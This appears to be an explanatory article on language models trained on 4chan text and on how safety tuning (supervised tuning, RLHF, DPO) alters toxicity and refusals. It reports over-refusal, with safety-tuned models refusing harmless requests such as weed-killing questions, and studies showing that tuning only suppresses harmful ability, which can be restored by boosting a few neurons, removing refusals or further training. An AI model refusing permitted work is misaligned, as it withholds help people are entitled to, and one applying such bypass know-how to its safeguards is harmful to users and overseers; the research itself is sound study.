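*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are probable in its training text. A model that imitates people better should produce more of them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

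This pattern held across model families. The largest model in the family that includes GPT-J was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The questions were also deliberately hard for models of this kind. The researchers tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. The remaining 437 questions make up just over half of the benchmark.

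Researchers can run TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test. They compute the probability that the model assigns to each of several reference answers and score each question by the share that goes to the true ones:

score = Σ_true p(a) / (Σ_true p(a) + Σ_false p(a))

None of the models in the 2021 paper did significantly better than random guessing. Most did worse, because they had learned popular false answers and gave them high probabilities.

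Under these conditions a model can improve by forgetting. Let s be a model's score and c the score for random guessing. If further training turns a fraction λ of its answers into random guesses, and leaves the rest as they were, the expected score becomes

(1 − λ) · s + λ · c

which is higher than s whenever s is below c. Suppose that guessing would earn 25% and the model earns 20%. Turning 40% of its answers into guesses raises its score to 22%, although it has learned nothing about mirrors or knuckles.

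Kurenkov gave essentially this explanation for Kilcher's result. GPT-J, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan all scored below chance on the multiple-choice test, with GPT-4chan the closest to chance. He predicted that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would raise the score further. He did not test this, but if the random strings damaged the model enough to make it guess at random, it would score at about chance, which is higher than GPT-4chan's score.

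GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers, but forgetting isn't the only possible explanation for that result. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment", a true but irrelevant remark, and a reply that mocks the person asking without making a factual claim would all pass. They therefore also graded whether answers were informative. The best model in their paper answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. A higher truthfulness score alone might just mean that a model changes the subject more often. The automatic grader was another weak point, since Lin and colleagues had not trained it on anything resembling /pol/ slang.

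Mellor and The Next Web both noted that Kilcher himself had suggested the benchmark might be at fault. Kurenkov, however, knew of nowhere that Kilcher had presented the result that way, and the model card simply reports the improvement. Either way, the scores do not support the claim that training on /pol/ makes a model more truthful.

### Yotsuba

frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a more recent model, allows a better test. Its developers continued training Qwen 2.5 7B, a base model from Alibaba, on more than 2 million threads from a cleaned version of the same /pol/ corpus. They then ran both models through 14 benchmarks with the same software. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

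| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions, multiple choice | 56.33 | 48.54 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 74.25 | 72.44 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 79.83 | 75.89 |
| Minerva Math | Harder mathematics | 36.30 | 27.78 |
| BBQ | Questions that invite a stereotyped answer | 49.32 | 47.49 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences (lower is better) | 66.49 | 68.87 |
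| ETHICS | Judgements about everyday right and wrong | 63.45 | 64.68 |

This time truthfulness fell by nearly eight percentage points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a score is at most about 1.7 points, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. frzr-labs attribute it to unverified conspiracy theories and satire in the training text, and contrast it with Kilcher's result.

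Conspiracy theories may have contributed, but they would not explain why the harder mathematics score fell even further. Yotsuba's scores fell on 10 of the 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which looks more like general forgetting. Forgetting could also explain why this result seems to contradict GPT-4chan's. In the formula above, making some of a model's answers random moves its score towards chance, which raises a score that started below chance and lowers one that started above it. Qwen 2.5 is a far stronger model than GPT-J and probably started above chance, although frzr-labs do not report the score expected from guessing.

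frzr-labs did not train a second copy of Qwen on the same amount of civil text, which would be needed to separate the effect of the posts' content from the effect of further training in general. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* includes such a comparison, with OLMo-1B.

Training Qwen on 2 million /pol/ threads barely changed its bias and ethics results. The CrowS-Pairs bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50. Qwen's score rose from 66 by about two points, while its ETHICS score improved slightly.

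These tests compare the probabilities that models assign to short texts somebody else wrote. They don't test the posts a model writes itself, so they don't show that Yotsuba is nearly as civil as Qwen. A model can do well at picking out which of two actions is wrong and still fill a thread with slurs. According to frzr-labs, Yotsuba consistently reproduces the tone and slang of /pol/ and can generate an entire thread from only an opening marker.

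Like Kilcher's bots, Yotsuba has trouble with images. Many threads make little sense without the images users were discussing, but frzr-labs kept those threads so that the corpus would stay large, and suspects that this makes the model's output less coherent. frzr-labs has been much more careful than Kilcher about distribution. Only researchers, institutions and safety teams that can prove their identity may have the weights, and the licence forbids showing the output to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it. These terms would rule out another Seychelles episode, but only if users followed them.

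### Other 4chan boards

v2ray's GPT4chan models also started from base models, so their behaviour owes nothing to an assistant's safety tuning that somebody later undid. v2ray made them because nobody else seemed to have produced a serious 4chan model since Kilcher's, and because the site offers coherent replies and entertaining topics. The release post includes no test results of any kind. Since the training data leave out /pol/, one would expect less talk of race and politics than from GPT-4chan, but nobody has published a comparison.

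*GPT4chan 8B sft ultrachat*, the offshoot that mixes v2ray's data with assistant dialogues, comes with one sample. In it, the user asks the model to continue a joke version of the Fibonacci sequence. The model quotes the request line by line, as 4chan users do, and then outputs several demands to know what it means. The answer is useless but contains no insult. One hand-picked sample is very little evidence, but it shows that a model can reproduce a forum's posting style without its abuse.

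### Assistant_Pepe and its starting models

In 2026, SicariusSicariiStuff's Assistant_Pepe series revived the idea that 4chan text might improve a model. AI-Radar reported the developer's claim that the 8-billion-parameter version outperformed NVIDIA's Nemotron "base model" after training on an extended dataset derived from 4chan, and that this training also changed its political alignment. The developer has since released versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters and makes stronger claims about the largest.

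Hobbyists often use "base" to mean whatever model they started from. Assistant_Pepe_8B started from a model that Featherless, in *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B-UltraLong-1M-Instruct_Abliterated*, describes as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its refusal mechanism removed. The developer of Assistant_Pepe_8B had removed it. If Assistant_Pepe_8B answers a question that an ordinary assistant would refuse, the most likely reason is that its starting model would have answered too. On a benchmark that marks refusals as failures, the earlier removal could also raise the score, and readers could wrongly credit the forum data.

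The developer's descriptions of the 32B version conflict about which model it started from. The 70B model card lists Qwen 2.5 32B, while *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026) lists Qwen3-32B. The second is more likely, since that card discusses Qwen 3 throughout. Qwen3-32B is a safety-tuned assistant and one of the models whose refusals Zhao and Dong removed. The developer reports having to push very hard to remove its assistant manner.

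The 70B version has the most impressive results, but its origin is the least certain. In *Assistant_Pepe_70B*, the developer credits its handling of long texts to a "Llama 3.1 70B base", but calls Llama 3.3 70B Instruct "the base" when comparing scores. On NatInt, the intelligence part of a leaderboard called UGI, the two Llama Instruct models scored 31.37 and 30.87, and Assistant_Pepe_70B scored 35.25. If it started from the untuned Llama, the Instruct models were tuned separately from it, and the comparison mixes the effect of the 4chan data with that of different instruction tuning. If it started from an Instruct model, the comparison is closer to a before-and-after test, but the result also reflects Meta's tuning.

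Someone other than the developer produced the leaderboard scores, but the evidence for what the developer calls "lateral thinking" is weaker. It consists of two trick questions, about how a man without limbs washes his hands and whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The model got both right on the first attempt, and the 32B version did not. Two questions are too few to establish a new ability, and because both models were trained on the same data, the difference between them is poor evidence that the data is responsible.

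The developer also rates how uncensored each model is, giving the 8B version 8.8 out of 10, the 32B version 7.5 and the 70B version 9.5. The 32B version apparently started from an assistant with its refusals intact, so its lower rating is consistent with the starting model having an effect. But these are one person's ratings of three models that also differ in size and family.

Even the models' insults may not come from 4chan. The developer describes adding a "negativity bias" to make the models mock their users, but does not say how much of that bias came from forum posts and how much from examples written or chosen for the purpose.

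### Toxicity scores

None of these developers reports a toxicity score for their model.

| Model | Starting model | Forum text | Results its developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | GPT-J 6B, base | /pol/, 2016–2019 | General benchmarks, including TruthfulQA |
| GPT4chan 8B and 24B | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, both base | Other 4chan boards, mostly 2023 | None |
| GPT4chan 8B sft ultrachat | Llama 3.1 8B, base | v2ray's data plus assistant dialogues | One sample reply |
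| Yotsuba | Qwen 2.5 7B, base | /pol/, 2016–2019 | 14 benchmarks, three of them on bias or ethics |
| Assistant_Pepe 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without refusals | 4chan, amount not stated | Comparison with Nemotron, self-rated censorship |
| Assistant_Pepe 32B | Probably Qwen3-32B, an assistant | Same data as the 70B version | Self-rated censorship |
| Assistant_Pepe 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, said to be base | 4chan, amount not stated | UGI leaderboard, two trick questions, self-rated censorship |

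The 37% figure for the /pol/ corpus describes posts that people wrote, so it cannot replace a measurement of model output, even for GPT-4chan. A model's output also depends on its prompt and sampling settings. Kilcher recommends setting both temperature and top-p to 0.8. Top-p limits the model's choice to the most probable tokens, in this case up to a combined probability of 80%. Both settings favour common phrases over rare ones. On most websites that would probably make the output milder, but some common phrases on /pol/ are insults, so the settings could make the output either milder or more insulting.

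Researchers could still test whether GPT-4chan was more or less abusive than the board it imitated. Kilcher logged his bots' exchanges with 4chan users and offered the data to AI researchers who contact him. They could score the bots' posts and a sample of the human posts with the same version of one classifier, then compare the scores.

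## How does safety tuning change a model's output, and by how much?

The developers of the 4chan models published no toxicity scores, but researchers have scored several mainstream models before and after tuning. In one comparison of four models, tuning cut the share of toxic outputs by between a third and nine tenths, depending on the model. Tuned models can still write abuse, and many also refuse some harmless requests. Much of this results from how the training works.

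### Supervised tuning

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with a reply they would like to see, and continue training the model on the pairs. The loss has the same form as in the original training, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the reply:

−log π_θ(y | x) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, y_t is its t-th token, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that reply. Tuning researchers write π where the earlier formulas had p.

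Safety tuning teaches a model civility only if the training examples are civil. One example in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) pairs a request for a list of the worst insults with a refusal that recommends kindness. Training on this pair makes the refusal more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, the combined probability of all other replies, including an actual list of insults, must fall.

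To find out how many such examples a model needs, the team took 2,000 questions from a collection Anthropic had gathered by paying people to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe replies, mostly refusals. The team then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 general instructions and trained three base models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on the result.

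When tuned without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Average harmfulness started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the training mixture, were enough for a large drop. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

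Bianchi and colleagues scored harmfulness with a classifier they had trained and with OpenAI's moderation service. They admit that using OpenAI's service could bias the result, because an OpenAI model had also written the safe replies. But two of the researchers compared replies without knowing which model had written them, and they too found the safety-tuned models safer. A more important limit is that all the harmful requests were direct, with no attempt to trick the model, so a few hundred examples may be far too few to protect against a determined user.

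The models also seem to have learned something narrower than a general rule against harm. Models trained on the original safety questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on safety examples phrased as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it wrote an argument for the same claim when told to.

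### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A supervised example contains one good reply and no information about bad ones. Someone also has to write that reply, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons.

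RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had supervised tuning. Software draws two replies to a prompt x from the model, and a person picks the better one. Let y_w be the preferred reply and y_l the other one (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). Developers then train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r_φ(x, y). The φ stands for this network's own weights. Developers commonly assume that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

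P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model scores each reply, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one reply to the other. The reward model's loss is the average of −log P over all the labelled pairs, where P is the probability given to the reply the labeller preferred. If people prefer a civil reply to an insult nine times out of ten, the best-fitting scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2.

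In the last stage the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to maximize

E_{x∼D, y∼π_θ} [ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · D_KL[ π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) ]

- E is the average over prompts x from a collection D and over the replies y that the model writes to them.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability of a reply under the model in training.
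- π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the same reply under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage.
- D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It equals Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and is zero when the two give every reply the same probability.
- β is a positive number that sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

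A reward model is accurate only for text similar to the replies people compared. The KL penalty is meant to keep the language model's output close to such text, because otherwise the model could produce nonsense that scores well. Without the penalty, the model might also produce only a single high-scoring reply instead of varied ones.

The objective has an exact solution. If π* is the model that maximizes it for a reward r, then

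π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best tuned model is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

In the invented example from the beginning, insults followed a taunt six times out of ten. If only two replies are possible, the reference model gives the insult a probability of 0.6 and the civil reply 0.4, so the odds of an insult are 1.5 to 1. If people prefer the civil reply nine times out of ten, optimal tuning divides those odds by 9^(1/β).

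| β | Odds of an insult divided by | Probability of an insult after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 1 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 6,561 | 0.02% |

Depending on β, the same human preferences can produce a model that insults people a third of the time or almost never. Even perfect RLHF would not reduce the probability of the insult to zero for any β, as long as the reference model gives the insult some probability and the reward is finite.

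### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious, because developers have to train a reward model and then keep generating and scoring new text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both steps. They solved the equation for π* for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only language-model probabilities, and developers can fit these directly to the labelled pairs. The loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO, is

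L_DPO = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} [ log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

The symbols mean the same as before, except that D is now a collection of labelled pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters through the reference model, so there is no separate penalty term.

To see what one pair does, let r̂(y) = β · log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is the reward implied by how much more or less probable a reply has become. Each training step then moves the weights in the direction

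β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

where ∇_θ is the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights increases a quantity fastest. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other. The σ in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is large when the model still ranks the two replies wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, training could ruin the model's output.

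For the earlier taunt example, we set β = 0.5 and use a pair in which the civil reply was preferred. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so both implied rewards are zero and the weight is σ(0) = 0.5.

| Probability of the insult | Implied reward, civil reply | Implied reward, insult | Weight on the next step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
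| 30% | 0.28 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 1.8% | 0.45 | −1.75 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so training on a single pair would keep making the insult rarer. If one person in ten preferred the insult, however, the data would also contain pairs that push the other way. When the probability of an insult has fallen to 1.8%, those pairs have a weight of 0.90 and the others have a weight of 0.10. Each pair favoring the insult then offsets nine pairs against it, and the probability stops falling. RLHF gives the same probability for β = 0.5.

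Real training is less tidy than this arithmetic because there are countless possible replies. The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities in a pair have changed relative to each other. Both can fall, as long as the insult's falls further, and the freed probability can go to a third reply that no one labelled, such as a refusal or another insult. Developers rely on similar replies sharing many of the same weights, so that making one insult less probable also makes others less probable.

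The labels determine whether the loss trains the model to be polite or abusive. The same loss would train it to be abusive if the two labels in every pair were swapped.

### Toxicity before and after tuning

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared four base models with the versions that Meta and Google had tuned to follow instructions. They used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, another 1,000 from that collection with severe toxicity scores above 0.75, and 100 each about race, gender, age and religion.

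Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier scored each output, and the researchers counted outputs scoring above 0.5 as toxic. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs before and after tuning.

| Model | All 2,400 prompts | 1,000 severe prompts | 1,000 random prompts | 100 gender prompts |
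|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 → 6.3 | 15.2 → 7.8 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 7 → 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 → 4.1 | 14.0 → 7.2 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 9 → 4 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 → 1.1 | 8.7 → 1.5 | 1.3 → 0.5 | 4 → 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 → 0.6 | 10.4 → 1.1 | 1.5 → 0.2 | 9 → 0 |

After safety tuning, toxic output fell overall in all four models, by 32% in Llama-2-7B and 91% in Gemma-2-2B. The severe prompts produced most of the toxic outputs both before and after tuning. On the random prompts, only 13 to 22 outputs in a thousand were toxic before tuning, so there was much less to remove.

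After tuning, Llama 2 produced more toxic outputs on the random prompts (28 in a thousand, up from 22), the gender prompts (15, up from 7) and the race prompts (one more). Llama 3.1 also did worse on religion after tuning, with nine toxic outputs, up from four. Llama 2's rise on random prompts is well within chance. Its rise on gender prompts is harder to dismiss, but with four models and six groups of prompts, a difference of that size somewhere in the table would not be surprising. These exceptions are weak evidence that tuning made Llama 2 more hateful, and better evidence that its improvement was mostly confined to prompts that were already very toxic.

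The choice of model mattered as much as tuning did. After tuning, Llama 2 still produced toxic output more often than Gemma-2B had before tuning, so readers can infer little about a model's absolute toxicity from the label "safety-tuned". Google's two models did best. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, which is a possible conflict of interest, although an automatic classifier did the scoring.

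One reason the percentages may not apply elsewhere is that they come from greedy decoding, which picks the model's most probable word at each step. Suppose a model must choose between an abusive word and a civil one. If tuning lowers the probability of the abusive word from 55% to 45%, the measured toxicity of that choice drops from 100% to zero. If tuning lowers it from 45% to 1%, the measured toxicity stays at zero, because the civil word was already more probable. A chatbot that samples its replies would choose the abusive word 10 percentage points less often in the first case and 44 points less often in the second.

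The classifier detects hate speech, so it could miss an ordinary personal insult. Refusals may account for part of the drop, but Hawkins and colleagues did not report them separately.

Hawkins and colleagues do not say whether they put the prompts into the tuned models' chat templates. If they did not, they tested the tuned models as text predictors, and those models might behave better as chatbots. If they did, the base and tuned models received different inputs, and some of the difference in their output came from the format.

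The models in the study have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the much larger assistants of 2026. The percentages can also change for the models in the study, since Hawkins and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could reverse much of the drop.

A company's tuning teaches helpfulness as well as safety. To isolate the effect of training against toxicity, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, applied DPO to four base models, including two from Hawkins's study. They followed the method of Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), who, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-2 to write two continuations of each of 24,576 Wikipedia sentences. One was GPT-2's normal continuation. For the other, they used PPLM to push GPT-2 towards abuse. Gehman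 and colleagues had tried the same technique to make GPT-2 less toxic.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to provoke abuse, and scored 20-token continuations with the open classifier Detoxify. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The paper reports the logarithm of perplexity, but the table shows perplexity itself.

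| Base model | Mean toxicity before DPO | Mean toxicity after DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 22 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 100 | 172 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

Training on these pairs alone reduced measured toxicity by between 50% and 60%. These are average scores on unusually provocative prompts, so they can't be compared with the percentages from Hawkins and colleagues. But preferences about toxicity were enough to produce a large drop, without any training in how to be a helpful assistant.

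The drop came with a loss of general ability in some of the models. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled, although the number of words its continuations shared with the real articles barely changed. A model damaged this much by safety tuning would be hard to sell, so commercial developers have good reason to mix safety tuning with other training.

### Does tuning erase the ability?

Training could make a model less toxic by destroying the mechanisms that produce abuse, or by leaving them intact but rarely active. The difference matters to anyone who releases a model's weights, since other people can then change those weights.

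The exact solution for RLHF only multiplies probabilities, which suggests suppression. Lee and colleagues studied what happens inside a real network, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 units called neurons in each. Every neuron has two lists of numbers, called the key vector and the value vector. The key vector determines which inputs activate the neuron. When the neuron is active, it adds the value vector to the model's internal state, which makes some tokens more probable and others less.

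The team trained a simple classifier, or probe, that recognised toxic comments from the model's internal state with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting just one of the value vectors from the model's final state lowered its average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305.

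DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, and the prompt "You are such a piece of" now most often led to the word "work". The value vectors for abuse hardly changed, and neither did any other part of the network, which suggests that DPO didn't erase the model's ability to produce abuse. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the internal state away from the region that activates them.

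Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by multiplying the key vectors of only seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons easier to activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while perplexity stayed the same. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write abuse without removing it. GPT-2 is an old and small model, but the conference version of the study also covers Llama 2 7B.

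The conclusion has held up better than the explanation that DPO works by quieting toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues took the untuned models and set the activity of only the toxic neurons to its average level after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons fully explained the improvement from DPO, this should have reproduced most of it. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama 3.1 and 2.5% in Gemma 2.

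The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. A little over half of all neurons moved the internal state away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards it, for a modest net shift away. Some neurons contributed less to toxicity than before, and others became more active in opposing it. When Yang and colleagues copied the post-DPO activity of all the neurons that helped to reduce toxicity, toxicity fell about as much as it had under DPO in Llama and Gemma, and more in GPT-2 and Mistral.

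This is consistent with the seven-neuron experiment. Turning up a few toxic neurons can be enough to make a model abusive, even if turning them down accounts for only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In both studies, DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged. Both teams suspect this is due to the KL constraint, which penalizes a model for moving far from its reference model, but neither tested this by running DPO without the constraint.

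More recent evidence concerns harmful compliance. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that a model needs in order to comply with a harmful request. They collected harmful replies from models whose safeguards they had bypassed. For each weight W they computed

W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful reply and ∂L/∂W is its rate of change as W changes. A strongly negative result means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful reply less probable. The team removed such weights unless they were also important for ordinary tasks.

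Researchers sharply reduced a model's compliance with harmful requests by removing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of its weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. Compliance fell sharply even when they disabled the model's refusals or wrote the first words of a compliant answer for it. Removing weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The model kept most of its general abilities, but it followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

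Harmful compliance was hard to remove from base models without damaging other abilities. It was much easier to remove from tuned models, so tuning seems to have gathered what harmful replies depend on into a smaller and more distinct set of weights. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, this separation appeared gradually. After supervised tuning, the separation still depended mostly on refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, the researchers could impair harmful replies even with refusals disabled.

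Orgad and colleagues take this as strong evidence that safety training causes the reorganization. But they acknowledge that it's difficult to distinguish the effect of safety training from that of longer training, and in OLMo each later stage builds on the earlier ones. Their best evidence against longer training as the explanation is that Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, showed no separation when its refusals were disabled.

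The knowledge behind harmful answers mostly survived both the reorganization from safety tuning and the removal of the weights. Models without those weights could still recognize a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. After training on harmful examples, they largely regained the ability to comply, though some produced answers with the right structure but little usable content.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO changed the model's weights only slightly, while Orgad and colleagues found that tuning reorganized the model. These results are compatible, because many small changes can alter which weights a behaviour depends on. The models were also trained very differently, with GPT-2 tuned on about 6,000 pairs aimed at toxicity and OLMo 3 put through several full stages of tuning. Orgad and colleagues studied harmful compliance rather than toxic language, so their results can't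 show that swearing has a compact mechanism of its own. In all three studies, the tuned models kept most of what they needed to produce the harm.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested their own models on 50 harmless prompts from the XSTest collection that look dangerous at first glance, such as asking where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds in a garden. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of them as unsafe.

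The model probably refuses harmless requests because of its training data. Most of the safety examples were refusals of alarming requests, so a word like "kill" was a good clue that the right reply was a refusal. None of the safety examples taught the model to answer a harmless request containing such a word, such as a gardener's. In these experiments, the problem was worst in models trained on the most safety examples, though 500 to 1,000 examples were enough to get most of the safety benefit.

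The same model did about as well as the others on general benchmarks of reading and reasoning, because those questions don't sound dangerous enough to trigger refusals. Toxicity scores don't penalise polite refusals, so a developer who looked only at these two kinds of test could keep adding refusals without seeing anything wrong.

A measurement from August 2026 suggests that much more capable models still have the problem. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They compared each one with an uncensored version of itself. Both versions answered harmless prompts from XSTest and from two other collections, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, in English and five other languages. GPT-5 mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers define the safety cost in a language L as

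Cost_L = P(uncensored answer preferred to safety-tuned answer | L)

If the judge always has to choose a winner, two equally good models will each win half the time, so 50% would mean that safety tuning had not made the replies less helpful. This number is most useful for comparing languages. It was higher in most of the other languages than in English, which means that safety tuning reduced helpfulness more in those languages. For example, Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection from harmful answers as English speakers, but in most of the models their replies lost more helpfulness.

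Safety training had only small side effects on Qwen3 in some languages because it often didn't work in them, and users of those languages were more likely to get harmful answers.

On OR-Bench-Hard, which contains the prompts closest to being unsafe, refusals accounted for most of the differences between languages in how much usefulness was lost to safety tuning. On XSTest and OR-Bench, tuning added about the same number of refusals in each language, yet the loss of usefulness still differed. The safety-tuned model usually answered the prompts on these two benchmarks, but its answers were less useful. When Yoon and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4.1, to explain the judgements, the reasons it gave most often were how practical the advice was and how much it covered. Counting refusals would therefore underestimate how much less useful safety tuning makes a model to someone with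 a harmless question.

The comparison is imperfect because removing refusals can change other things about a model, and the uncensored version is only a stand-in for a model that never had safety training. A language model also judged the answers, and it may rate longer or more detailed ones higher even when they are no better. The prompts were chosen because they sound dangerous, so safety tuning presumably worsens answers to ordinary questions, such as those about train times or irregular verbs, much less.

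## Does toxic training text make the finished model more harmful?

Safety tuning leaves most of a model's ability to write abuse intact, so many developers also try to keep abuse out of the training text. Toxic text makes a base model more toxic, but most people use only tuned models. In the most direct experiment so far, a model trained partly on 4chan posts was more toxic than its clean counterpart before tuning and much less toxic after DPO. This result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the models were small and several studies that seem to support it did not measure toxicity.

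### The case for filtering

A base model imitates its training text, so removing insults from the text should make them rarer in the output. Filtering could also be harder to undo than tuning. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect of DPO by adjusting seven neurons, but a similar adjustment couldn't restore behavior that a model never learned.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes filtering as the most common safety measure in pretraining, the initial next-token training on a large corpus. Developers can combine filtering with tuning. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual and other "not safe for work" material from the corpus and trained a second copy of the model on safety data.

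In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained base models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4, a 2019 snapshot of the web, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources. They first scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output.

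Deleting text is a fairly blunt method, though. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour, to find the examples most responsible for toxic output. Deleting up to 10% of the examples and retraining the model lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered toxicity by a third but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21%.

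Their alternative is to keep the toxic text and train the model against it. If T is the set of positions at which a text has toxic tokens, the loss becomes

−Σ_{t∉T} log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) + λ · Σ_{t∈T} log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The first sum is the usual loss on the tokens not marked as toxic. The second has the opposite sign, so the model lowers its loss by making the toxic tokens less probable, and λ sets the weight of this sum. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1 and marked about 2% of the tokens. They report that this cut toxicity to as little as a tenth of its level under ordinary training and a third of its level under DPO, and that adding tuning lowered it further.

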